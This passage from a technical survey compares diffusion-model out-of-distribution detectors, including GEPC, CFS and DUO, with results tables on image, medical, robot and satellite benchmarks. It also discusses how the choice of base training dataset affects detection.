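EigenScore changes a noised input slightly and measures how the denoiser's output changes. Two other detectors from 2026 also change the input and measure the response. GEPC makes large changes, such as flipping the image, and checks whether the output changes in the same way. DUO makes small changes, as EigenScore does, but measures the response in a middle layer of the network.

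### Flipping the input and flipping the output back

GEPC, short for group-equivariant posterior consistency, relies on a link between the symmetry of a dataset and the symmetry of its score. Let g be a transformation that only rearranges pixels, such as a left-to-right flip, and suppose that every noised image y is as probable as its flipped version. Then log p(gy) = log p(y), and differentiating both sides gives

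g⁻¹ s(gy) = s(y),

where s is the score. Flipping the input, computing the score and flipping the result back therefore gives the same answer as computing the score directly. If the clean data have the symmetry, the noised data have it too, because Gaussian noise is equally likely in any arrangement of the pixels.

The detector measures how far a frozen network departs from this equation:

1. Add noise to the image to get y, and call the network for the score s(y).
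2. Apply a transformation g to y, call the network again, and undo the transformation on the output.
3. Compute the disagreement, r(y, g) = g⁻¹ s(gy) − s(y).
4. Divide ‖r(y, g)‖² by ‖s(y)‖², and average the result over the transformations.
5. Do the same at a second noise level, and look up how unusual the two values are among those of ID images.

*GEPC* uses seven transformations: the identity, left-to-right and top-to-bottom flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and shifts by one pixel in each direction, where pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. The identity always gives a disagreement of zero, so only the other six contribute.

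The method assumes that the ID data roughly have these symmetries. A network should then learn to treat ID images symmetrically, but its training doesn't force it to do so for inputs far from the training data.

### Too little symmetry and too much

Many datasets lack these symmetries. Faces are nearly always upright, and a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9. *GEPC* lists strongly oriented data as a limitation, but its measurements suggest that the symmetry assumption is wrong even for CelebA, one of its main benchmarks. With CelebA as both the base dataset and the ID data, the disagreement before calibration had AUROCs below 0.001 against all three OOD datasets, which means that nearly every face had a larger disagreement than nearly every OOD image.

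This result is not very surprising, since a model of upright faces can be expected to respond differently to an upside-down face. The density estimate raises the AUROCs above 0.999 because it also flags disagreements that are too small for a face. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, calibration raises the AUROC from 0.136 to 0.840. The uncalibrated results are all consistent with disagreements being smallest for house numbers, larger for CIFAR photographs and largest for faces, whichever dataset counts as normal.

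GEPC would also fail if the ID data were exactly symmetric and the denoiser ideal. The equation above would then hold for every y, including noised OOD inputs, so the disagreement would always be zero. This happens in the earlier Gaussian example, where the score at σ = 1 is −y/2 and flipping y before or after halving it gives the same result. GEPC therefore cannot detect the faded images there, or any other OOD input. On real data, it must depend on asymmetries in the training data or on errors of the network.

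*GEPC* supports the method with a different Gaussian example. For data from N(μ, σ²I), the score is −(x − μ)/σ², and its average squared length doesn't depend on μ. If g reverses the sign of every pixel, the squared disagreement is 4‖μ‖²/σ⁴, which does depend on μ. The paper concludes that GEPC can detect a shift in the mean that can't be detected from score lengths.

But this calculation gives each dataset its own score, whereas a detector uses one network for all inputs. If that network is exact for data centred on zero, the disagreement is also zero on the shifted data. However, the squared length of the network's score rises by ‖μ‖²/σ⁴ on average, so in this example the simpler statistic detects a shift that GEPC misses.

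The paper's general lower bound for OOD inputs, (√B − √E)², has the same gap. Here B measures how asymmetric the OOD data's own score is, and E measures how asymmetric the network's error is relative to that score. If the network is perfectly symmetric, its error contains all the asymmetry in the OOD score, so E equals B and the bound is zero.

### GEPC's results

With a model trained on CelebA and 16 network evaluations per image, GEPC averaged 0.908 over the nine pairs on which SCOPED had averaged 0.892 and DiffPath-6D 0.918. The average hides a sharp divide:

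| ID vs OOD | GEPC |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.880 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.897 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN | 1.000 each |

GEPC's detection is almost perfect on the five pairs that include CelebA, so with a model of faces it is evidently very good at telling faces from other images. On the other four pairs it averages 0.793, slightly below SCOPED's 0.805 and well below DiffPath-6D's 0.848. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have much the same symmetries, which would explain why GEPC does little better than chance on that pair.

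*GEPC* also tests radar images of the sea, with a model trained on ordinary photographs of scenes. Patches of open water are the ID data, and patches with a ship or its wake are OOD. Water looks similar from most angles, so the symmetry assumption is more plausible here. A map of the disagreement shows where in the patch the ship is. The AUROC was 0.853 for ships from the same radar collection and 1.000 for ships from another one, though differences between the collections may have raised the second figure. For ships from the same collection, the paper also lists a false-positive rate of zero at a detection rate of 95 per cent. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, so one of these figures must be wrong.

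GEPC scored lower in a later test by its inventors. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on the same models, noise levels and data splits. With two models trained on CelebA, GEPC averaged 0.749 and 0.745 over twelve pairs, the nine above plus three with Textures as OOD data. This version of GEPC used eight evaluations instead of 16, but in the original tests halving the evaluations lowered the average by only about 0.03.

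### Reading activations from inside the network

Rouzoumka and colleagues propose a replacement that ignores the network's output. Most diffusion networks for images are U-Nets. An encoder turns the image into smaller and smaller grids with many channels, and a decoder enlarges them again, with the encoder's activations as additional input. The replacement, Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), adds a little noise to the image, calls the network once, and records the activations of one late decoder block and one deep encoder block. It reduces each channel to its mean and standard deviation over the image, and scores the input by

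average of (z − μ)² / v,

where z is one of these numbers, and μ and v are its mean and variance over ID images. Because the deviations are squared, values that are too low count as much as values that are too high.

CFS chooses blocks by comparing two variances. A good block has activations that differ a lot between ID images but change little when the same image gets a different noise sample. On one model, the blocks chosen this way averaged 0.886, compared with 0.895 for the best possible choice.

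With two network designs and two base datasets, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, CFS averaged between 0.887 and 0.928. MSMA, which uses score lengths at several noise levels, came second in all four comparisons with 0.790 to 0.881. Most of CFS's performance comes from the decoder block, and CFS with this block alone averaged between 0.886 and 0.919. Rouzoumka and colleagues prove that adding the encoder block can't reduce the separation, but the proof accounts for correlations between activations, which the detector ignores. With one of the CIFAR-10 models, adding the encoder block lowered the average from 0.919 to 0.916.

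Activations can look normal even when the network responds abnormally to small changes. Javid and colleagues give an example with a single feature φ. ID inputs x are uniform between 0 and 1, where φ(x) = x. OOD inputs are uniform between 2 and 2.5, where φ(x) = 2(x − 2). The feature's values are uniform between 0 and 1 for both groups, so no detector that uses only these values can do better than chance. But φ's squared slope is 1 for every ID input and 4 for every OOD input.

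### How DUO works

DUO measures slopes of this kind in a decoder layer and combines them with reconstruction error. For each image, it proceeds as follows:

1. Noise the image to get y, and draw 32 random directions, each a vector v of length 1.
2. For each direction, call the network on y + 0.1v and on y − 0.1v, and record the activations φ of the chosen layer. The response is [φ(y + 0.1v) − φ(y − 0.1v)] / 0.2.
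3. Write the 32 responses as the rows of a matrix R, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of RRᵀ. Apart from a constant factor, these are also the largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance, taken around zero, which would be a far larger matrix.
4. Do this at three noise levels, turn each sum into a Z-score, and take a weighted average. This is the sensitivity.
5. Measure the squared error of a single denoising step at five noise levels, and add up the Z-scores.
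6. Rescale both results to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images, which gives z_J for the sensitivity and z_R for the reconstruction error. The final value is γz_R + (1 − γ)z_J, with γ between 0 and 1.

DUO treats an input as suspicious only if its final value is high. It uses its ID samples to put the two signals on the same scale but doesn't fit a density to them, so it can't flag an input because its reconstruction error is too small.

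#### Why a middle layer

If step 2 used the network's output, the responses would reflect the posterior covariance, by Miyasawa's identity. Javid and colleagues argue that later layers can weaken a useful response before it reaches the output, and they show this in the two-sheet model, where the OOD data lie halfway between two sheets of ID data.

Suppose one feature in the network is the probability that the noised point came from the upper sheet. With sheets at +1 and −1 and σ = 0.3, this probability has a slope of about 5.6 at the midpoint and almost zero at the sheets, so the feature is much more sensitive for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Changing the later layers could keep the output flat near the midpoint. If the sheets are far apart compared with the noise, this hardly changes the training loss, because ID inputs rarely land there. The output can then be less sensitive for OOD inputs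 than for ID inputs, even though the feature is as informative as before.

This shows that measuring before the output can help, but it assumes a convenient feature. We can't tell from the theory which layer of a trained network has such a feature, or whether any does. In the networks that Javid and colleagues examined, the best decoder layers responded more strongly to OOD images than the output did. With SVHN as OOD data, these layers responded more strongly to OOD images than to ID images, while the output did not.

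#### Choosing the layer with rotated images

DUO chooses its layer by testing each candidate on a few hundred ID images and altered copies of them, rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flipped top to bottom. For each layer, it computes the AUROC for separating the altered copies from the originals by their sensitivity, then averages this over the alterations and noise levels. It keeps the layer with the highest average.

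For CIFAR-10, a layer in the middle of the decoder did best, with an average of 0.87. The best layers reached only 0.73 for CIFAR-100 and 0.69 for SVHN. In tests with real OOD data, middle layers also generally did better than the earliest layers and the output.

GEPC assumes that a rotated ID image is still normal, while DUO uses it as a stand-in for an OOD image. For microscope slides or satellite photographs, which have no right way up, the rotated copies would look like any other ID images. Every layer would then score about 0.5, making the choice of layer arbitrary. Such data would need other alterations. For robot trajectories, Javid and colleagues added noise, shuffled the time steps or reversed time.

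#### When adding the two signals helps

Whether reconstruction error improves on sensitivity alone depends on three numbers. Let Δ_R and Δ_J be the differences between the OOD and ID means of z_R and z_J, and let ρ be the correlation of z_R and z_J over ID images. The distance between the OOD and ID means of the combined value, in ID standard deviations, is

d = [γΔ_R + (1 − γ)Δ_J] / √(γ² + (1 − γ)² + 2γ(1 − γ)ρ).

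If the weights could be any numbers, including negative ones, the largest possible value would satisfy

d² = Δ_J² + (Δ_R − ρΔ_J)² / (1 − ρ²).

The second term is the gain over sensitivity alone, and it is zero only if Δ_R = ρΔ_J. A signal that carries no information about OOD inputs on its own can therefore help. For example, if Δ_J = 1, Δ_R = 0 and ρ = −0.5, setting γ = 1/3 raises d from 1 to 1.15. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC rises from 0.760 to 0.793. Reconstruction error helps here because ID images with unusually high sensitivity tend to have unusually low errors, so the two deviations partly cancel.

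The correlation was negative for all four ID datasets in the main test, ranging from −0.10 to −0.37. Δ_R and Δ_J depend on the OOD data, which the builder doesn't have, so DUO estimates them from the rotated and flipped copies and computes γ from the estimates. The weight was 0.21 for CIFAR-10, 0.32 for CIFAR-100, 0.44 for SVHN and 0.51 for CelebA.

This fails if the real OOD data shift the reconstruction error in the other direction. Altered copies of CIFAR images had larger errors than the originals, which made Δ_R positive, but images of house numbers have much smaller errors. The best weight for reconstruction error could then be negative, which DUO doesn't allow.

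### DUO's results

The main test uses twelve pairs, with 500 ID and 500 OOD images for each. DUO's figures come from diffusion models trained on the ID data.

| ID vs OOD | Reconstruction error only | Sensitivity only | DUO | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
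| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
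| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| Average | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

DUO's average of 0.897 is clearly better than EigenScore's 0.838, and it varied by only about 0.005 between random seeds. Most of the gain comes from the three pairs with SVHN as OOD data, where reconstruction error fails and EigenScore does worse than on any other pairs except the CIFAR-100 ones. DUO and EigenScore perform about equally well on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 vs CelebA.

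Combining the signals helps most when SVHN is the ID data, because reconstruction error then separates ID from OOD inputs nearly perfectly and sensitivity does not. On CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, adding reconstruction error lowers the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.839, because it ranks most of these images in the wrong order.

The details of the sensitivity measurement matter less. The average stayed between 0.892 and 0.897 with one, two or three eigenvalues, and between 0.892 and 0.901 with 24 to 48 directions. Summing all 32 eigenvalues lowered it to 0.862, so the strongest responses are the most informative.

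#### The weak pairs

All three pairs with CIFAR-100 as ID data score below 0.85, and CIFAR-100 vs CelebA is close to chance at 0.544. Sensitivity contributes nothing on that pair (0.501), and reconstruction error alone does better (0.697).

Javid and colleagues attribute part of the remaining weakness to the choice of layer and noise levels. When they used some OOD images to make this choice, the average rose to 0.920. For the CIFAR and SVHN models, those images came from CelebA. CIFAR-100 vs CelebA rose from 0.544 to 0.769 and CIFAR-10 vs CelebA from 0.872 to 0.941, while the average over the other ten pairs did not change. Knowing the OOD dataset in advance therefore helps to detect that dataset, but the test provides no evidence that a better choice would help in general.

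#### Other datasets

Javid and colleagues ran further tests on near-OOD pairs and larger images:

| ID vs OOD | DUO | EigenScore | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 0.952 | 0.899 | 0.993 (DiffPath) |
| CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 0.855 | 0.755 | 0.995 (DiffPath) |
| ImageNet-64 vs SVHN | 0.952 | 0.755 | 0.901 (LMD) |
| ImageNet-64 vs Textures | 0.813 | 0.709 | 0.860 (DiffPathV2) |
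| FFHQ-256 vs animal faces | 0.999 | 0.532 | 0.818 (GEPC) |
| FFHQ-256 vs microscopy | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.998 (DiffPath) |

ImageNet-64 is ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, and FFHQ-256 contains portrait photographs at 256 × 256. The near-OOD test consists of the TinyImageNet pairs and the two pairs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. DUO averages 0.835 on this test and EigenScore averages 0.794. DiffPath's scores on TinyImageNet are oddly high, given that it scores only 0.554 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet photographs have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, and DiffPath may be detecting traces of the shrinking.

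DUO improves most clearly on EigenScore in telling human faces from animal faces, where EigenScore is barely above chance. DUO used only eight directions in that test to save memory. On photographs of scenes from two other collections, EigenScore still does slightly better, scoring 0.877 to 0.977 against DUO's 0.830 to 0.955.

No published test compares DUO with CFS, which also uses the decoder's activations but needs one network evaluation instead of 197. It is therefore unclear how much the perturbations improve on the plain activations.

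DUO also still needs a model trained on the ID data. In Javid and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, DUO scored 0.544, far below DiffPath's 0.887 and SCOPED's 0.821. DiffPath used a model trained on CelebA, the OOD data of this pair, which may explain its advantage. Javid and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether DUO's sensitivity would also work with a model trained on other data.

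## Choosing the data the diffusion model was trained on

DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the in-distribution (ID) data, while DiffPath uses one fixed model for every task. Using a fixed model avoids this training, but the model may not have learned anything that helps distinguish the ID data from other inputs.

### What each statistic assumes

Reconstruction error relies on the ID model. The earlier decomposition of the error shows why, once it allows for any base dataset B. For inputs from a source X, the average squared error of the ideal denoiser D_B is

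V_X + E‖D_X(y) − D_B(y)‖²,

where D_X is the ideal denoiser for X and V_X is that denoiser's own error. Call the second term M_X, the mismatch between the base model and X. The difference between the OOD and ID errors is then

(V_OOD − V_ID) + (M_OOD − M_ID).

If the base dataset is the ID data, M_ID is zero and the second bracket can't be negative, but with any other base dataset the bracket can have either sign. For example, suppose the ID data are CIFAR-10 photographs, the OOD inputs are celebrity faces, and the model was trained on celebrity faces. Then M_OOD is zero and M_ID is positive, so the mismatch makes the OOD inputs look more normal.

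The posterior covariance has a similar problem. With a model trained on faces, it describes how much the faces that could have produced the noised image differ from one another. There is no reason to expect this variation to be larger for OOD inputs than for in-distribution photographs of ships.

With a fixed model, a one-sided test can't work well in both directions, because each image's score stays the same when the ID and OOD datasets are swapped, as with UFCOD's energies. If the AUROC for A vs B is 0.9, the AUROC for B vs A must be 0.1, and the two average 0.5 however good the network is. Abdi and colleagues ran one such test as a baseline, the likelihood-based detector ITD (information-theoretic diffusion). With a model trained on CelebA, its AUROC was 0.012 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.989 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10.

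DiffPath, SCOPED and UFCOD avoid this by comparing each new input's value with those of ID samples. The comparison works only if ID and OOD inputs produce different values, which depends on what the network has learned.

### DiffPath with four base datasets

Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath-6D with four base datasets and with an untrained network. The first column of results below shows their average over twelve pairs of datasets. The other two columns separate the pairs that include CelebA from those that don't.

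| Base dataset | All 12 pairs | 6 pairs with CelebA | 6 pairs without CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.853 | 0.818 | 0.888 |
| ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.857 |
| SVHN | 0.838 | 0.814 | 0.861 |
| None (random weights) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

The CelebA model's lead over the CIFAR-10 model comes entirely from the pairs that include CelebA, as does about five sixths of its lead over the ImageNet model. Heng and colleagues also attribute the gap between the CelebA and ImageNet models to these pairs. On the other six pairs, the four trained models score within about 0.03 of one another.

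The largest difference is on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where the CelebA model scores 0.897 and the other three score between 0.482 and 0.502. The CelebA model was trained on the OOD data, an advantage nobody can rely on in practice.

A diffusion model trained on the ID data often detects OOD inputs better than one trained on another dataset. With SVHN as ID data, the SVHN model averages 0.992 and the other models average 0.958 to 0.969. With CelebA as ID data, the CelebA model averages 0.999 and the others 0.853 to 0.899. The exception is CIFAR-10 as ID data, where the CIFAR-10 model averages 0.804 and the CelebA model 0.808, excluding the CIFAR-10 and CelebA pair.

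#### A fixed model has a fixed input size

The ImageNet model takes 64 × 64 pixel images, while the other three take 32 × 32. CIFAR images must be enlarged to fit it, which blurs them, but the larger CelebA images are shrunk. A detector can then separate the two datasets by their blur. With this naive resizing, the ImageNet model reached an AUROC of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. Heng and colleagues corrected this by first shrinking the CelebA images to 32 × 32 and then enlarging both sets, and the AUROC fell to 0.502.

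The correction also changes which base dataset looks best. Without it, the ImageNet model would have averaged 0.942 over the twelve pairs, ahead of CelebA's 0.931. Even with the correction, the ImageNet model receives blurred versions of all CIFAR and SVHN images, so its results reflect the difference in image size as well as the choice of dataset.

#### CelebA as a general-purpose base

Abdi and colleagues nevertheless recommend CelebA as a base for anomaly detection in general. Their detector, DiffPathV2, averages 0.946 with a CelebA model and 0.760 with an ImageNet model. Here the lead widens when the CelebA pairs are excluded, with averages of 0.975 and 0.675.

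The CelebA model's advantage over the ImageNet model comes mostly from two pairs. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the ImageNet model's AUROC is almost zero, which suggests a fault in the experiment. The same fault may explain the gap on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where the CelebA model scores 0.949 and the ImageNet model 0.086. On the other four pairs that don't include the CelebA dataset, the ImageNet model is slightly better, with an average of 0.990 against 0.976.

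Abdi and colleagues also report that ITD does better with the ImageNet model, with an average AUROC of 0.762 against 0.426, and conclude that the best training data depends on the detector. But ITD's ImageNet results can't all come from one fixed, one-sided statistic. With such a statistic, the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA and for the reverse pair should add up to about 1. They do with the CelebA model, but with the ImageNet model they are 1.000 and 0.910.

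Explanations of CelebA's success also conflict. Abdi and colleagues suggest that faces work well because they are so similar, whereas Barkley and colleagues chose the same model for SCOPED because CelebA is "large and diverse". They also note that they set SCOPED's noise levels without looking at OOD data, but their base dataset had already done well in earlier tests on the same pairs, so OOD data influenced the design indirectly.

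The evidence for choosing CelebA is weak outside tasks that involve faces. In the six dataset pairs without CelebA images, CelebA and ImageNet are the only training sets that differ from both datasets in every pair. On these pairs, DiffPath scores 0.026 higher with CelebA than with ImageNet, but the difference in input size may be the cause.

### Why broader training data can be worse

A model trained on many kinds of image might seem the safest choice for a general detector. A linear example shows how breadth can hurt. Suppose the base data are Gaussian and have variance b in some direction. The exact noise prediction in that direction is the noised input's coordinate multiplied by

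σ / (b + σ²).

At σ = 1, this factor is 0.99 for b = 0.01, 0.5 for b = 1 and 0.01 for b = 99. The network treats any variation as noise in directions where the base images hardly vary, so its noise prediction there is large, and treats variation as part of the image in directions where they vary a lot. A statistic that sums over all directions therefore responds mainly to differences in directions where the base images hardly vary, and a broad dataset has fewer such directions.

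Training on a narrow dataset doesn't guarantee good detection either, because the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data may differ only in directions where the diffusion model's training data vary a lot. Real networks are also far from linear, but the linear example still fits a pattern in medical images and, less clearly, in control data.

#### Medical images

Abdi and colleagues test SBDDM, their five-step version of DiffPath, on five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images, and on COVID-19 X-rays, all resized to 128 × 128 pixels. For the near-OOD tests, they treat some classes of each dataset as normal and the rest as OOD. In datasets with two classes, images of healthy patients are normal and images of sick patients are OOD.

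Several base datasets were compared on two of these tests. The blood test uses BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells, and the pneumonia test uses chest X-rays.

| Base dataset | Blood cells | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.597 | 0.456 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.886 | 0.738 |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| All colour MedMNIST datasets | 0.775 | – |
| All greyscale MedMNIST datasets | – | 0.597 |

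A model trained on ImageNet does badly on both, which fits Heng and colleagues' warning that models of natural images may not suit medical ones. But training on medical images doesn't ensure a good result either. Pooling the colour datasets lowers the AUROC on blood cells to 0.775, although the pool includes BloodMNIST and PathMNIST, each of which works well as training data on its own. Abdi and colleagues suggest that mixing the datasets reduces differences in curvature between the paths. They recommend a large, consistent base dataset.

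The PathMNIST label on the pneumonia result may be a mistake. A model trained on stained tissue slides seems an odd choice for X-rays, and according to another part of the paper, the greyscale tests use TissueMNIST, a different dataset. The main results list the same 0.868 for pneumonia.

A large dataset of a different kind of image can also work better than a small one of the right kind. Abdi and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of normal blood cell images and compared them with a model trained on about 90,000 PathMNIST images. The PathMNIST model performed better until the others had about 10,000 training images. That figure comes from a single benchmark and could be very different for another pair of datasets.

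Across all six benchmarks, models trained separately on each in-distribution dataset average 0.778 on unfamiliar classes, compared with 0.833 for the pretrained models. On images from other datasets, the separate models do better, averaging 0.983 compared with 0.937. The pretrained models do worst on COVID-19, where they score 0.707 on images from other datasets. The better choice depends on whether the detector has to find rare diseases or reject the wrong kind of scan.

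#### Recordings of simulated robots

Barkley and colleagues test SCOPED on simulated robots as well as images. In the robot tests, each input is one step of behaviour, made up of the robot's observation, its action, its next observation and the reward it received. A buffer is a collection of these steps.

On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, SCOPED separated every pair of buffers with an AUROC of 1.000. Some pairs came from different tasks, such as standing and walking with the same humanoid, and others from controllers trained on the same task that differed only in their random seed. This is too sensitive for some purposes, since an engineer may not want an alarm when a second, equally good controller moves a little differently.

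The D4RL benchmark is harder. For each robot it has four buffers:

- random, from an untrained controller;
- medium, from a partly trained one, with about a third of expert performance;
- expert, from a fully trained one;
- medium-replay, with everything the medium controller did while it was learning.

SCOPED separated most pairs of datasets almost perfectly for two of the robots, a hopper and a two-legged walker. It did less well for a four-legged ant, especially at separating medium from expert or medium-replay. Medium-replay is the most diverse of the four datasets, but models trained on it were consistently weaker detectors for the hopper and walker, and helped in only some cases for the ant.

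Barkley and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that broader coverage helps. They argue that an expert's behaviour is varied but coherent, while a replay buffer adds noisy and inconsistent movements. But the training buffer apparently also served as the ID data in these tests, so the two changed together. Broad ID data makes OOD inputs harder to detect whatever the model, because it already includes much of what is in the other buffers. Isolating the effect of the training data would require keeping the ID and OOD buffers the same and changing only the data the model was trained on.

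### Training on the recorded data itself

In control problems, a diffusion model trained on the ID data is often the natural choice because the recordings already exist. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on a fixed set of recordings without letting it try out actions. The main danger is that the controller overestimates the value of actions missing from the recordings.

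Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models on the recordings. One learns which actions are usual in a given situation and the other learns which situations occur. For each action that the controller proposes, DOSER does the following:

1. Add noise to the action, denoise it once, and measure the distance to the original.
2. Treat the action as unfamiliar if this error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded actions.
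3. For an unfamiliar action, predict the next situation with a separate learned model, and check in the same way whether that situation is familiar.
4. Encourage the action if the next situation is familiar and looks at least as valuable as the one that the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise penalise it.

DOSER trains both diffusion models for detection, so it isn't training-free. It does satisfy the assumption behind reconstruction error, because the base dataset and the ID data are the same. Whether an action is normal also depends on the situation, which an unconditional model of actions could not take into account.

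Wang and colleagues found that this error separated unfamiliar actions better than a conditional autoencoder's error did on all the D4RL datasets they compared. DOSER's average normalised return over nine datasets was 93.2, against 93.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. A version of DOSER that penalised every unfamiliar action averaged 91.6, and an earlier method that does much the same with an autoencoder averaged 91.4. Better detection seems to have added little to the resulting controllers' return, although these last two methods also differ in other ways.

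### Training data that nearly match the ID data

Often a model exists for data that are close to the ID data but not identical. Le Bellier and Audebert examined this case by exchanging their two satellite models. They used the model of German landscapes to find changes after the flood in Louisiana, and the Louisiana model for the flood in Germany. These AUROCs are for their deterministic reconstruction method, with the better distance for each task:

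| Task | Region | Model of the same region | Model of the other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before vs after the flood (LPIPS) | Germany | 0.879 | 0.840 |
| Before vs after the flood (LPIPS) | Louisiana | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Dry vs visibly flooded (squared error) | Germany | 0.836 | 0.700 |
| Dry vs visibly flooded (squared error) | Louisiana | 0.869 | 0.760 |

Le Bellier and Audebert describe the differences as slight, which is true of the first task, but the AUROC fell by more than 0.1 on the second. With LPIPS, the AUROC for detecting flooded areas in Germany fell from 0.753 to 0.458. Over all sixteen comparisons of method, distance, task and region, the exchange lowered the AUROC eleven times and raised it five times, with an average loss of about 0.05.

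In the decomposition, a model from the other region adds a mismatch to both the ID and the OOD errors. If it adds about the same amount to both, the ranking stays the same. The errors still increase, so a threshold from the old model would reject too many normal images. With LPIPS, the exchange did less harm to the method that was better at telling the two regions apart. One-step denoising distinguished German from Louisianan landscapes with AUROCs of 0.796 and 0.821, much better than the deterministic method. The exchange hardly changed its average AUROC on the flood tasks, while the deterministic method lost 0.09.

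#### When the detector receives damaged inputs

A diffusion model trained on exactly the right kind of object can still be given unfamiliar inputs. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen, 2024) studies scanners that take X-ray projections from only a few angles to reduce the radiation dose. The standard method for turning projections into an image, filtered backprojection, produces an image full of streaks when there are so few angles. A diffusion model can fill in the missing information, and since it is already used for that, it could also serve as the detector.

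They tested this with handwritten digits instead of patients. They trained one model only on 4s, another only on 7s and a third only on 8s, and for each chose three similar digits as OOD data. The detector adds noise to the streaky image at twelve levels, restores it from each, and averages the Z-scores of the errors, much as DDPM-OOD does.

Comparing the streaky image with its restoration detects out-of-distribution inputs only slightly better than chance. With 9 to 18 angles, the AUROC averages 0.579 over the nine pairs of digits. The model was trained only on clean digits, so it removes the streaks from normal images too, and the error is large for every image.

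The best of the six error measures tested makes two changes. It adjusts the image during restoration to keep it consistent with the measured projections, and it compares projections instead of images. This raised the average AUROC to 0.866, but results ranged from 0.990 for 8s against 3s to only 0.393 for 7s against 1s.

Using the measurements can also hide OOD inputs. For 4s against 7s, the AUROC fell from 0.896 with 4 to 6 angles to 0.734 with 9 to 18. With measurements from enough angles, the scanner can reconstruct a 7 correctly even though the model was trained only on 4s, so the error stays small. Missing such a 7 is harmless if the purpose is to warn of bad reconstructions, but it is a failure if the purpose is to find abnormal objects. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues propose mixing in the error of a restoration made without the measurements, with more weight the further the measurements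 are from those of an average training image. This helps in such cases but makes detection worse in some others.

### Large text-to-image models

The largest available diffusion models generate images from text. Using one as the fixed model would be convenient, but published tests of this are hard to find. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which covers detecting unfamiliar inputs, introduces the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion as a way to synthesise new images from a prompt, which is a different task from measuring how the frozen network responds to an input.

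Results from smaller models don't show whether a text-to-image model would work as a detector. Text-to-image models have very broad training data, which was no advantage in the ImageNet and pooled medical tests. But they are far larger than the networks in those tests and may have learned features that make up for it. Their noise prediction also depends on the prompt, so a detector would need a fixed or empty prompt, and this choice could affect the results as much as the noise level does.

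### A rule for choosing

A good model of the ID data is the preferred choice if one already exists. One-sided tests such as DDPM-OOD, EigenScore and DUO nearly require one, though a model of very similar data may work, as with the satellite images. The model's training images should also have been processed in the same way as the detector's inputs.

If there is no such model, the statistic should use a density or reference set fitted to ID samples, and the base dataset should be large, consistent and of the same general kind as the ID data. For medical images, a large medical dataset is preferable to ImageNet or a mixture of everything available. With around 10,000 ID images or more, training a new model is a serious alternative. For ordinary photographs, the base datasets tested so far perform similarly, and there is no reason to prefer CelebA unless faces are involved.

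Someone who has several base models to choose from but only ID samples can't compare the models' AUROCs on the real OOD data. They can compare them on altered copies of ID images, as DUO does to choose a layer, or on a few foreign datasets set aside for the purpose. None of the studies above chose its base dataset this way, so the check is untested, and a base model that does well on rotated images may still fail on other inputs.

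Some results would show that the choice was wrong:

- The same network with random weights does about as well. Its training then contributes nothing to the detection.
- A trivial statistic does as well, such as average brightness or compressed file size.
- The AUROC on the altered copies or foreign datasets is close to 0.5, or well below it despite a fitted density. A value well below 0.5 may also point to a mistake in resizing or scaling the images.
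- Two base models that both seem suitable rank the same images in opposite orders, as the CelebA and ImageNet models did for DiffPathV2 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. At least one of the two detectors is then responding to something other than the difference between the datasets' contents.

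## Choosing noise levels, calibrating and setting a threshold

After choosing a base model, the builder must choose the noise levels, combine the resulting values into one number, and decide how large that number must be for an input to be flagged as OOD. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a good statistic fail, and the builder has only ID samples to guide the choices.
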